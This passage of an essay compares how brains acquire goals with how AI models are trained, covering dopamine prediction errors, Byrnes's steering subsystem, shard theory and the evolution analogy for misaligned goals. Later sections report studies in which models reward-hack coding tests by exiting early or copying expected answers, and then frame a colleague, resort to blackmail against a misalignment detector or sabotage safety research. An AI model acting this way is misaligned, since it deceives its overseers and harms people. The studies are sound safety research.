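| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, with no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With training, the error moves from the juice to the light. If a sound always came before the light, the error would move back to the sound in the same way. An animal can therefore come to value the first step of a long sequence that ends in a reward.

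### The dopamine evidence and a rival account

Neurons in the midbrain release the transmitter dopamine in many other parts of the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that these neurons signal errors in the prediction of reward. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes recordings from monkeys in which the neurons fired faster when juice came unexpectedly. Once a visual cue predicted the juice, they responded to the cue instead, and they slowed down if the expected juice didn't come. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that when a reward comes late, the neurons slow down at the moment it was due and fire faster when it arrives.

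In the simplest models, a cue gains value only if a reward has followed it. But *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) found that dopamine neurons in rats also respond to cues that have never come before a reward, if the rats can infer their value from other things they have learned. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* found that some dopamine neurons responded more when a reward failed to come, the reverse of what the theory predicts, and that this response was correlated with rats' efforts to get the next one.

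*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) challenges the theory more directly. Thirsty mice learned that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. One group heard the tone about once a minute, which gave 50 rewards in a daily session, and the other about once every ten minutes, which gave 6. The first group needed 94 trials to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time, even though the second group received about a tenth as many rewards. The dopamine response to the tone also took a tenth as many trials to develop in the second group.

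Standard models assume that an animal learns more when a cue and a reward are paired more often in the same period. Burke and colleagues explain their result with a model in which the brain works backward from each reward to learn which cues came before it. In this model, dopamine signals that one event may have caused another.

The mouse results are good evidence against a fixed learning rate. They are weaker evidence against prediction errors, because a prediction-error model could let its learning rate rise with the time between rewards, although the standard theory gives no reason why it should. Researchers also disagree about experiments designed to distinguish the two accounts. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened a learned association more when they came without warning than when another cue announced them, and took this as support for prediction errors. *Memory erasure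 by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that animals may treat the two cues as equivalent, which would protect the original association. In both accounts, rewards teach an animal to care about things that were not rewarding at first, so the dispute matters less for a theory of goals.

### Where does the reward come from?

The equation takes the reward *r* as given. In a video game, the programmer sets it, but in an animal, some part of the brain has to identify juice as rewarding. Byrnes attributes this function to the steering subsystem.

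*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, last revised in January 2026, estimates that the learning subsystem, which it now defines to include the amygdala, makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It compares the steering subsystem's contents to the part of a tax program that lists the special rules for each state. One rule in the steering subsystem responds to undernourishment by producing a feeling of hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain.

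The genome can wire rules like this only to neurons whose role it fixes in advance. A mouse has an innate circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird, and makes the mouse run. The visual cortex can also learn to recognize birds, but the mouse's experience determines which neurons do this, so the genome can't wire a rule to them. Human social life makes the problem harder. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, even though the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist.

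Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. They belong to the learning subsystem and are probably in and around the striatum. Each one learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. A child's first taste of cake shows how this would work.

1. The brainstem detects sugar and sends out a signal.
2. The Thought Assessor for that signal receives input from many cortical neurons. It strengthens its connections from those that helped predict the signal, including the ones that represent cake, and weakens the rest.
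3. The next time the child sees or imagines cake, those neurons fire and the Thought Assessor predicts sugar before any arrives.
4. The steering subsystem responds to the prediction much as it would to sugar. A plan that leads to cake therefore feels attractive and stays in mind, while a plan with a poor forecast gives way to another thought.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits. One predicts how good a thought is overall, which makes it similar to *V* in the equation, and others predict things like goosebumps or crying.

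If this is right, the child's new goal is about cake, a learned concept, and people with the same innate drives can end up with very different goals. A drive for social approval might lead one person to study chess and another to restore motorcycles. The dopamine neurons that responded to inferred value fit this account fairly well, because they suggest that value can attach to what an animal understands about its world as well as to cues that came before a reward.

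### Do cell types support the division?

The mouse study that found so many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem was one of several recent atlases that sort neurons by which genes are active in them, reviewed by Chen and Macosko (2026) in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum consist largely of the same few types repeated many times, whereas most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own. Neuroscientists had expected the most variety in the cortex, where one estimate reached 1,000 types.

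Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to function. A general learning algorithm can run on many copies of one circuit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding units. Each innate behavior needs special circuits. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence while the brain keeps food out of the airway.

Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialized cost functions, argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less. If much of the brain's evolutionary innovation is in its training signals, neuroscientists may have more to teach engineers about those signals than about learning algorithms.

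The cell counts alone can't establish this, because a circuit for swallowing adds to the variety of cell types without helping to train the cortex. Stimulation experiments are more informative. In rodents, stimulating different groups of cells in these regions can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like loneliness, all of which could serve as training signals. Chen and Macosko's review has not been peer reviewed, and it isn't independent support for Byrnes, because they credit him with inspiring the idea. Marblestone himself says that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated.

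### Is the division too clean?

The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both of Byrnes's subsystems, and even fruit flies have a center for learning. His division resembles the discredited theory that a newer thinking brain sits on top of a primitive "lizard brain," but he rejects that theory's account of evolution.

Other objections are harder to answer. The learning subsystem starts with some structure, such as the rat's innate ability to make maps, and cell types vary modestly across the cortex. The steering subsystem also changes during life. Puberty, body fat and social rank alter the strength of an animal's drives, although Chen and Macosko compare this to changing the value of a variable in a program rather than rewriting the program.

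The line between hardwired and learned rewards is even less clear in songbirds. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, so it can be only partly hardwired.

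Byrnes's account of goals can still hold if the boundary between the brain's steering and learning systems is blurry, because it needs only some innate signals that train learned values. This blurriness is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to give a machine good goals by writing a small, separate steering module. If the reward in a brain depends heavily on what the brain has already learned, the designer of a similar machine would have to predict what the machine will learn.

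### Needs that depend on the body

Most brain rewards depend on the state of the body. Water is worth a great deal to a thirsty animal and little to one that has just drunk. One simple way to write this is to make the reward equal to the reduction in some measure of need:

$$r = D_{\text{before}}-D_{\text{after}},\qquad D=(\text{shortfall})^2.$$

If an animal is 3 units short of water, a drink of 1 unit is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If it is 1 unit short, the same drink is worth 1, and if it needs no water, the drink overshoots and is worth −1.

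No single drive controls an animal for long, because satisfying it makes some other need more urgent. The value of a cue also has to change with the animal's condition. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats learned to dislike a cue that predicted an extremely salty liquid, but found the cue attractive when they were short of salt. Social needs may work similarly. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead a mouse to seek more contact when it rejoins others.

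Little in the training of current AI systems plays this role. A coding model that earns credit for passing tests gets nothing more once all the tests pass, which is a bit like being full, but the next task earns just as much credit however many it has already solved. Developers often combine several rewards, and they may penalize a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. These rules limit how training can change the model, but they don't represent a reserve that it uses up and has to restore. A robot that earned a reward for recharging, but only when its battery was low, would be a closer match.

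Chen and Macosko suggest that this gap may be part of why it is difficult to align AI, meaning to get it to pursue the goals its developers intend. Evolution produced many opposing drives that keep one another in check, while engineers train powerful learners without anything comparable. The suggestion is speculative, and drives that can be satisfied don't always produce modest goals. Some people, for example, keep pursuing money long after they have enough to eat. Money is a learned concept that serves many needs, some of which are never fully met.

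### How does the training of language models compare?

A language model first learns to predict text. This training also produces errors, but they measure only how low a probability the model gave the actual next token. No token counts as good or bad, and nothing like hunger or pain guides the learning. The closest parallel in the brain is the cortex learning to predict sensory input.

Reinforcement learning comes afterward. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as rewards. For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answers instead. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's score is compared with the average. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is then 0.75 above the average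 and each wrong one 0.25 below it, and training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely.

Subtracting an expected reward from the actual one is the same idea as δ, so this part of the brain account applies well to artificial networks. It applies because engineers use the same mathematics, so it would still hold if dopamine turned out to do something else.

The comparison is weaker for the value estimate. In Byrnes's account, the brain's estimate helps to choose every thought throughout life. The method above uses its average only during training, and the finished model doesn't need it. A model might still develop some internal measure of how promising a plan is, but researchers would have to look for it inside the network. A model's rewards also usually stop when training ends, whereas a person's steering subsystem continues to drive learning.

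Language models also differ from brains in that the system that grades them can use concepts. The hypothalamus can't represent a concept like honesty, which creates the problem that Thought Assessors solve. A reward model built from a language model already represents honesty to some degree, and so does the model it grades. Developers can therefore reward honesty more directly than evolution could, though the reward model may misjudge it. When the reward is a simple score, a learner may find a way to raise the score without doing the job. One system trained on a boat-racing game went around in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race.

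The particular goals of brains carry over least to artificial networks. Human and squirrel brains have similar learning subsystems, but people learn to deceive one another and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things. Byrnes therefore expects that a brain-like machine would need a few drives, such as curiosity, to become intelligent, but would lack compassion and guilt unless engineers worked out how to add them. As evidence that intelligence doesn't require these social instincts, he points to some highly capable people who seem to lack them.

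This argument is strongest for a machine that learns from rewards alone. A language model also learns from a vast amount of text by people with the usual social instincts, and it can imitate how they talk and reason. No brain learns this way, so we can't infer from brains whether a model that imitates people also has their goals. But a person who lacks compassion may still describe it well, so a model's good descriptions of compassion are weak evidence that it would act compassionately.

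Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's account may have little bearing on language models. He writes that the account has little to offer AI safety if these models can reach general intelligence without a more brain-like design.

### Do more capable systems pursue goals more consistently?

Many warnings about superintelligence assume that a very capable system would pursue one goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, doubted this because people are intelligent but often work against their own aims. He tested the idea with an informal survey of 14 scientists. Four of them listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, which he described partly as how well a single fixed set of goals explains the entity's behavior. (One person filled two roles.)

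Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suggests that people may find it harder to understand what intelligent creatures are doing. A crow might therefore seem less coherent than a sea anemone even if it isn't.

He also points out that a less coherent system can still be more effective. A system that becomes ten times as capable but applies half the share of its ability to its goal is still five times as effective. The survey is therefore weak evidence that smarter machines would be less dangerous, even if the rankings are right.

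Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and partly variance if its answers differ between attempts. Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. These models all date from 2025 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

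Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because hard questions need more reasoning. But even on the same question, errors were less consistent in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the target before they could reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

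A critic writing as RobertM objects to this conclusion in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. The measure is a ratio, so a system that almost never fails would count as highly incoherent if its few failures were random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. He also notes that in another family of models, Gemma 3, larger models were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for the measure and that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for alignment.

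The experiments are useful evidence that long tasks make current models erratic, but they reveal little about whether training gives a model stable goals. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives matched what people wanted on those tasks. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. A model could also pursue the same unwanted goal in a different way each time, and it would look incoherent in a test that compared only its steps.

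Human inconsistency doesn't settle the question for machines either. When someone plans a diet after breakfast and eats cake at night, much of the change is predictable from hunger, though it may look incoherent. When a language model gives different answers to the same question, the cause is usually the random choice of tokens, and averaging several answers removes much of the variation. If engineers made that process more reliable, a model could become more consistent than a person without having to overcome anything like competing bodily needs.

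## Does human evolution predict what goals a trained AI will have?

Comparing a person's learning with a model's training leaves out the evolution that produced the person. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet people want friends, music and money, and many use contraception to avoid having children. Training an AI system on an objective might likewise produce a system that pursues something else. Many arguments that advanced AI is dangerous rely on this analogy.

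### How training for one thing can produce another goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system was optimized to do from what the system itself tries to achieve. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer chose its shape, but the cap has no goal. A planning program has a goal because it searches through possible plans for those that score well. Training is also a search, through possible settings of a network's weights, and it could produce a network that does its own searching, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

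Training picks the weights θ* by

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\rm base}(\pi_\theta)\right],$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the behavior that weights θ produce and *O*<sub>base</sub> measures how well that behavior meets the training objective. The network's own goal doesn't appear in the formula. Two networks with different goals get the same score if they behave alike during training.

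Suppose a network earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will do equally well in training. They will behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

Substitute goals also had practical advantages over a direct goal of reproducing. A child who cared only about reproducing would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Pain teaches the child to avoid such injuries much more quickly. Early humans also could not learn from their senses that DNA exists, so a goal defined in terms of genes would have required an innate model of genetics.

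Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can happen. They don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny, and they base their main case on other arguments.

Yudkowsky relies much more heavily on the analogy with human evolution in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that humans are the only known case in which an outer optimization process has produced general intelligence, and that selecting humans for one simple, exact objective did not make that objective their goal. He expects the same of the first AI systems that perform well in training.

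He also argues that what people wanted separated from what spread their genes late and suddenly. By his dates, humans had been advancing quickly for about 40,000 years when farming began, and even farming did not cause the separation. Contraception and other technology caused it much later, within a short time. A rapid gain in an AI system's abilities could similarly cause many safety measures to fail at once.

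His third claim is that abilities carry over to new situations better than goals do. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so training corrects the belief. A goal that happens to match the objective in every training situation causes no errors during training, so there is nothing to correct. The intelligence our ancestors evolved therefore still worked when humans set out to land on the Moon, but human behavior no longer served reproduction as well.

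### Natural selection or a lifetime?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks AI training should be compared with a person's lifetime of learning rather than with evolution. Natural selection adjusted people's genomes, not their thoughts. Genomes shape the brain's learning rules and innate drives, and each person acquires goals by learning with them. If we already know a person's learning rules, drives and experiences, we learn nothing more about their goals from how those rules and drives evolved. AI training adjusts the network that does the thinking, as learning does in a person's brain.

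| | Natural selection | A person's lifetime | Training an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes for learning rules and innate drives | Synapses | Weights |
| What the process favors | Passing on genes | Innate rewards and accurate predictions | High reward or low loss |
| How often it makes a change | Once a generation | About twice a second, by Pope's guess | At every training step |
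| Number of known cases | One species with human-level intelligence | Billions of people | Many models, all fairly recent |
| Example of a gap between signal and goal | People use contraception | People refuse some intense pleasures | Models cheat on tests |

Pope's comparison also leads to a different interpretation of contraception. A person who uses contraception today grew up in the modern world and learned from it. On Pope's account, that person is like a new model that engineers trained with an old recipe on new data. The evolution analogy instead treats humans as a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then behaved differently in the modern one.

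This is a good correction, but it only partly removes the problem. The recipe came from the ancestral environment, and today it produces people whose behavior spreads their genes less reliably than it did then. A company that reused an old reward system for a new kind of task could have a similar problem.

Pope finds human lifetimes more reassuring than human evolution as evidence about AI goals. People come to value things that relate fairly predictably to what they found rewarding, though they don't simply pursue whatever their brains reward. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't want a future without them, even if given enormous power. Pope roughly estimated that he based 66 percent of his expectations about these goals on human lifetimes, 4 percent on evolution, and the rest on other evidence, such as economics and existing AI systems. He said he had not thought deeply about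 this estimate.

One objection is that people start with nearly the same innate drives, some of which support compassion, whereas AI developers have to find suitable rewards. That search looks more like evolution than like a childhood. Pope replies that people blind from birth lack every innate reward that depends on sight and still develop ordinary human values, so the process that forms values can't be very sensitive to the exact set of innate rewards.

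But blind people still have the other human drives. Byrnes's example of capable people who seem to lack compassion suggests that some differences in innate drives matter a great deal. Human lifetimes are good evidence about how goals form from a given set of rewards, but much weaker evidence about which goals form when the rewards are unlike ours.

### Could evolution have made us want descendants?

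Pope developed his view with Alex Turner, another AI researcher, as part of shard theory. In this theory, a few fairly simple innate rewards train a person's many values. Turner explains why evolution might have been unable to directly install a goal like having descendants.

He starts from a problem in AI. Suppose we want a network to value trees. The network will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training we can't tell which units will represent it, so we can't write a program that reads the concept and rewards the network for thinking about more trees. The genome has the same problem. It can't wire a rule to the neurons with which a mouse learns to recognize birds, and for the same reason it can't include a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes us afraid of them.

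Turner's argument applies only to concepts that the brain has to learn. The genome could still connect a reward to an innate detector, such as one for cute faces.

Turner considered whether a concept might form in roughly the same part of the brain in everyone, so that evolution could wire a circuit to that location. But in people born blind, the areas that would normally process sight take on other functions, and their concept of a person probably forms somewhere else. They still care about other people, which a circuit wired to the usual location couldn't explain. Turner at first put the chance that evolution had found a way to detect when someone is thinking about other people at less than 4 percent. As he heard more arguments in 2022, he raised his estimate for several such mental events to 8 percent and later lowered it to 3 percent.

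If Turner is right, human goals don't match reproduction because evolution could reward sex and make a baby's face appealing, but had no way to reward the thought of having more descendants. Developers don't need to know where a network stores a concept, because a person or another model can use the concept to grade the network's answers. Developers can still reward wrong answers by mistake, and more than one goal can produce the right answers.

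#### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory is close to a blank-slate view of the mind. He argued that the genome never has to locate a concept in a finished brain, because genes vary at random and the variants that build more successful animals spread. If evolution could build only what the genome could locate afterward, he reasoned, it could never have produced a spine or a retina either.

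His main evidence comes from studies of twins. A 2015 analysis combined 2,748 papers on 17,804 traits, with more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Heritability is a ratio:

$$\text{heritability}=\frac{\text{variation associated with genetic differences}}{\text{total variation among people}}.$$

Political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable, while growing up in the same family usually has little effect on how people differ. Miller adds that the heritability of behavior often rises with age. He thinks shard theory implies it should fall, because experience would gradually outweigh whatever genes set up before birth.

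Pope replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50 percent. He said shard theory is about how genes can influence values and doesn't predict how much they do. Byrnes, whose ideas helped inspire the theory, isn't surprised that heritability rises with age, because someone whose innate drives make authoritarian ideas appealing may not encounter those ideas until adulthood.

Byrnes also points out that he likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbor Dani, and that nobody thinks he has a gene for each of these preferences. His genes probably influence his sense of taste and his feeling for scenery, and the specific preferences come from experience.

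Fuentes and Bird (2022) criticize such statistics more broadly, arguing that heritability doesn't measure the relative contributions of nature and nurture. If everyone inherited the same liking for sugar and differed only because of experience, the heritability of that liking would be zero, even though the liking was innate. Conversely, a political opinion can be heritable even though the genome contains nothing specific to politics.

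I think Turner's argument still holds despite this objection. The twin studies show that genes and values are related, but not that the genome can attach a reward to a particular learned concept. The comparison with a spine doesn't show this either, because a spine forms in the same place in every embryo, while a learned concept may form in different places in different brains. Evolution might still have produced an indirect mechanism, such as a simple innate detector that helps train a more complex one. Byrnes's Thought Assessors work roughly this way. Such a mechanism would produce goals that only approximate what evolution selected for.

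### Which conclusions depend on the comparison?

A system can end up with goals that differ from its training signal, whether we compare training to evolution or to learning within a person's lifetime. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed everyone else, even though pressing it would maximize their brain's reward. They learned to care about other people's welfare partly through rewards, but they now care about it for its own sake.

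How far a model's goals are likely to differ from its training objective depends much more on whether training is compared to evolution or to learning within a lifetime. Evolution suggests that the goals may have little to do with the objective, since few people care how common their genes become. Lifetime learning suggests a closer relation, as when people who grow up with dogs stay fond of them. Pope's comparison to lifetime learning seems better here, because evolution could act on our goals only through a small genome and a few innate rewards, while training changes a model's weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues point out the same difference. Yudkowsky had expected people to cite this kind of information bottleneck, and he answered that they were setting aside the only known case of general intelligence emerging from such an optimization process.

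#### Why the human break was sudden

The timing depends on the comparison even more. Pope attributes humanity's rapid rise to culture. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns disappears when it dies, so only genes carry information forward. If a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, it makes

$$2\times(6.3\times10^{8})\approx 1.3\times10^{9}$$

updates in the time that natural selection makes one. Once people could teach their children, even one ten-thousandth of that learning would have let culture advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

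Treating one brain update as equal to one generation of selection is only a guess, but even if the ratio were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be much faster than genetic evolution. AI developers have no comparable gain left unused, because they already put most of their computation into training one large model rather than training billions of short-lived learners to make one small change to the design. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

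He accepts that AI progress could speed up sharply for other reasons, especially if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data. Researchers can study both processes in existing systems, so they don't need evidence from evolution to predict them.

#### Can abilities outrun goals?

Yudkowsky claims that abilities generalize further than goals because the world corrects false beliefs but not unintended goals. This argument depends less on evolution than it seems to, since it would be no stronger or weaker if humans had never evolved.

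The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small example of the effect in an artificial network. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still find its way through the level, but it didn't pursue the goal its designers intended.

The reward in that experiment was correct, since the agent earned it only for getting the coin. But two goals fit the training equally well, as in the maze with red doors. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. When the right answer to every multiple-choice question in training was A, the model learned to choose that position rather than the correct answer.

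Both cases support the claim on a small scale, but neither shows that goals usually generalize worse than abilities. The researchers chose training data that fit both the intended goal and another one. Moving the coin around during training would remove that confusion, though others might remain.

### What do models learn from a faulty reward?

Sometimes the reward itself is flawed, as in the boat-racing game where a system circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Researchers call exploiting such a flaw reward hacking. For example, a coding model might make a program exit before the tests run, so that the grading software records a pass.

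In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on its coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Some sabotaged AI safety research or reasoned about harmful goals. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more broadly. Outside researchers didn't have Anthropic's models or training tasks and couldn't repeat the study exactly, so two groups built their own versions.

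#### A test on four open models

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained four publicly available models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. The models had between 7 billion and 120 billion weights. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings.

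The researchers then gave the models six tests of wider misbehavior. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI program if another human manager breaks the rules. The model can frame someone by inventing a violation.

When the prompt described the loopholes, the most misaligned run that Golechha and colleagues highlighted gave bad responses an average of 6.4 percent of the time across the six tests. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents instead. One run of the smallest model in that version averaged 12.8 percent, mainly because it framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials. But a similar model that had no loopholes to exploit also drifted somewhat toward misbehavior, so cheating may not explain all the increase. The largest model changed little when the prompt described the loopholes, and Golechha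 and colleagues concluded that the models cheated consistently but did not consistently become misaligned in wider ways.

#### When developers permit the cheating

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program early or copying the expected answers into its code. In runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training.

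Jose and Stastny scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. Eight came from simulated conversations with an automated auditor. The other two were the trading assistant test and a test in which the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misalignment. Scores rose as the model started to cheat, and final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs where it cheated. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

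The researchers repeated the training with an extra instruction that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. Anthropic had found the same thing. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested, so the method may not work everywhere.

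Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's general opinion of cheating before training it on the coding problems. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than in any of the five earlier runs. If the documents had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of this happening.

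Jose and Stastny suggest that the model already associated reward hacking with being misaligned, and the documents strengthened this association instead of replacing it. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views the model did not already associate with it, the model did adopt those views after learning to cheat. So the effect of a reward depends partly on what a model has already learned from text.

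Natural selection has no good equivalent of this, because the genome's reward circuits can't respond to what someone thinks a rewarded action means. Learning within a lifetime is a closer comparison, since a child who bluffs at cards because the rules allow it doesn't usually become a liar, while a child who secretly cheats might. Still, I doubt anyone could have predicted from human childhood that the documents would make the model's behavior worse while its stated opinion improved.

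These experiments measure behavior in artificial situations, mostly with AI models as judges. A model can behave badly in several tests without having one stable goal. The training was also short, at 24 steps in Jose and Stastny's standard runs, and the models were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. The results are good evidence that a faulty reward can affect behavior well beyond the task, but weaker evidence about what goals a highly capable system would have.

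### Is the analogy still needed?

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019, human evolution was a useful example of how a system could come to pursue something other than its training objective. Researchers can now point to the agent that ignored the coin or the language model that always looked for answer A. These examples are easier to check because anyone can change the reward or training data and rerun the experiment.

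Yudkowsky could reply that experiments on weak models can't settle what a much more intelligent one would do, and that humans remain the only known case of general intelligence. The first point is serious. The second matters less because some of the causes that shaped human goals don't act on AI systems.

Pope compares human evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, a mistake that has little to teach other carmakers. The comparison goes too far, because one cause of the human mismatch clearly does apply to AI. Several goals can produce the same behavior in training. But the small genome, the loss of most learning at death and the difficulty of rewarding a learned concept all mattered in human evolution, and none of them limits AI training in the same way.

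I would therefore give the analogy little weight in predicting how far an AI system's goals will differ from its training objective, and almost none in predicting how suddenly the difference will appear. Researchers can directly test whether abilities generalize better than goals. They could train models of increasing size on tasks consistent with two different goals, then move each model to a new setting and record how often it keeps its skill and how often it pursues the intended goal.

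## Where does reasoning from brains to machines go wrong?

The evolution analogy predicts AI goals poorly because several causes that shaped human goals don't act on machines. Other arguments from brains fail before they get to machines, because the people making them misread the biological evidence or explain it wrongly. Some of these mistakes appear in published research as well as in casual debate.

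### How researchers score a model against a brain

Many researchers compare artificial networks with brains by checking how well one predicts the other. They show the same pictures to an animal and to a network, and they record how strongly a neuron responds to each picture. Then they look for a weighted sum of the network's activations that matches the neuron:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_j w_j\,a_j(x).$$

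Here *a<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is the activation of unit *j* for picture *x*, and the researchers choose the weights *w<sub>j</sub>* to fit the recordings. They then test the same weights on new pictures and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The network's score is the average of these correlations over many neurons.

A high score means that the network's activations carry information about what the neurons do. It doesn't show that the network works like a brain or shares other features of brains. For example, a neuron might respond to the shape of a face while a unit in the network responds to the texture of skin. Because shape and texture nearly always occur together in photographs, the unit will predict the neuron's response to photographs well, but not its response to line drawings, which show the shape without the texture.

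Fitting a network to brain data also accounts for much of its match with the brain. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) compared many networks with a region of the human brain that helps recognize objects, and found that fitting improved the match by 124 percent. If very different designs all score well after fitting, a good score is weak evidence that any one of them shares the brain's design.

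### Grid cells and the modelers' choices

The dispute over grid cells shows how much a resemblance can depend on the people who build the model. Each grid cell in a rat's brain fires whenever the rat reaches one of many points that form a hexagonal lattice on the floor. Neuroscientists think these cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position from one's own movements. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* reported that artificial networks trained on path integration also develop hexagonal grid cells, as long as activity can't go below zero. This seemed to explain why brains have them.

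Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to find out how often they develop grid cells. Each network had to work out its position in a simulated arena 2.2 meters wide from a starting point and a series of velocities. Most learned to do so with an error under 10 centimeters, but few developed grid cells, even though the researchers counted any network with at least one grid-like unit as a possible success.

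Whether grids developed depended on how the network's output encoded position. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids. Neither did networks whose output units each responded most strongly at one location and more weakly farther away. Grids appeared only when each output unit was also suppressed in a ring around that location, and then only with particular settings.

The ring matters because it favors a pattern that repeats at a certain spacing. If a pattern repeats with spatial frequency *k*, its strength in such an output is roughly

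$$\tilde f(k)=\alpha_E\sigma_E e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2}-\alpha_I\sigma_I e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2},$$

where the first term comes from the central peak and the second from the wider ring. The first term alone is largest at *k* = 0, which means no repetition. The second term mostly removes low frequencies, so with suitable settings the maximum moves to a frequency above zero and the network learns a repeating pattern.

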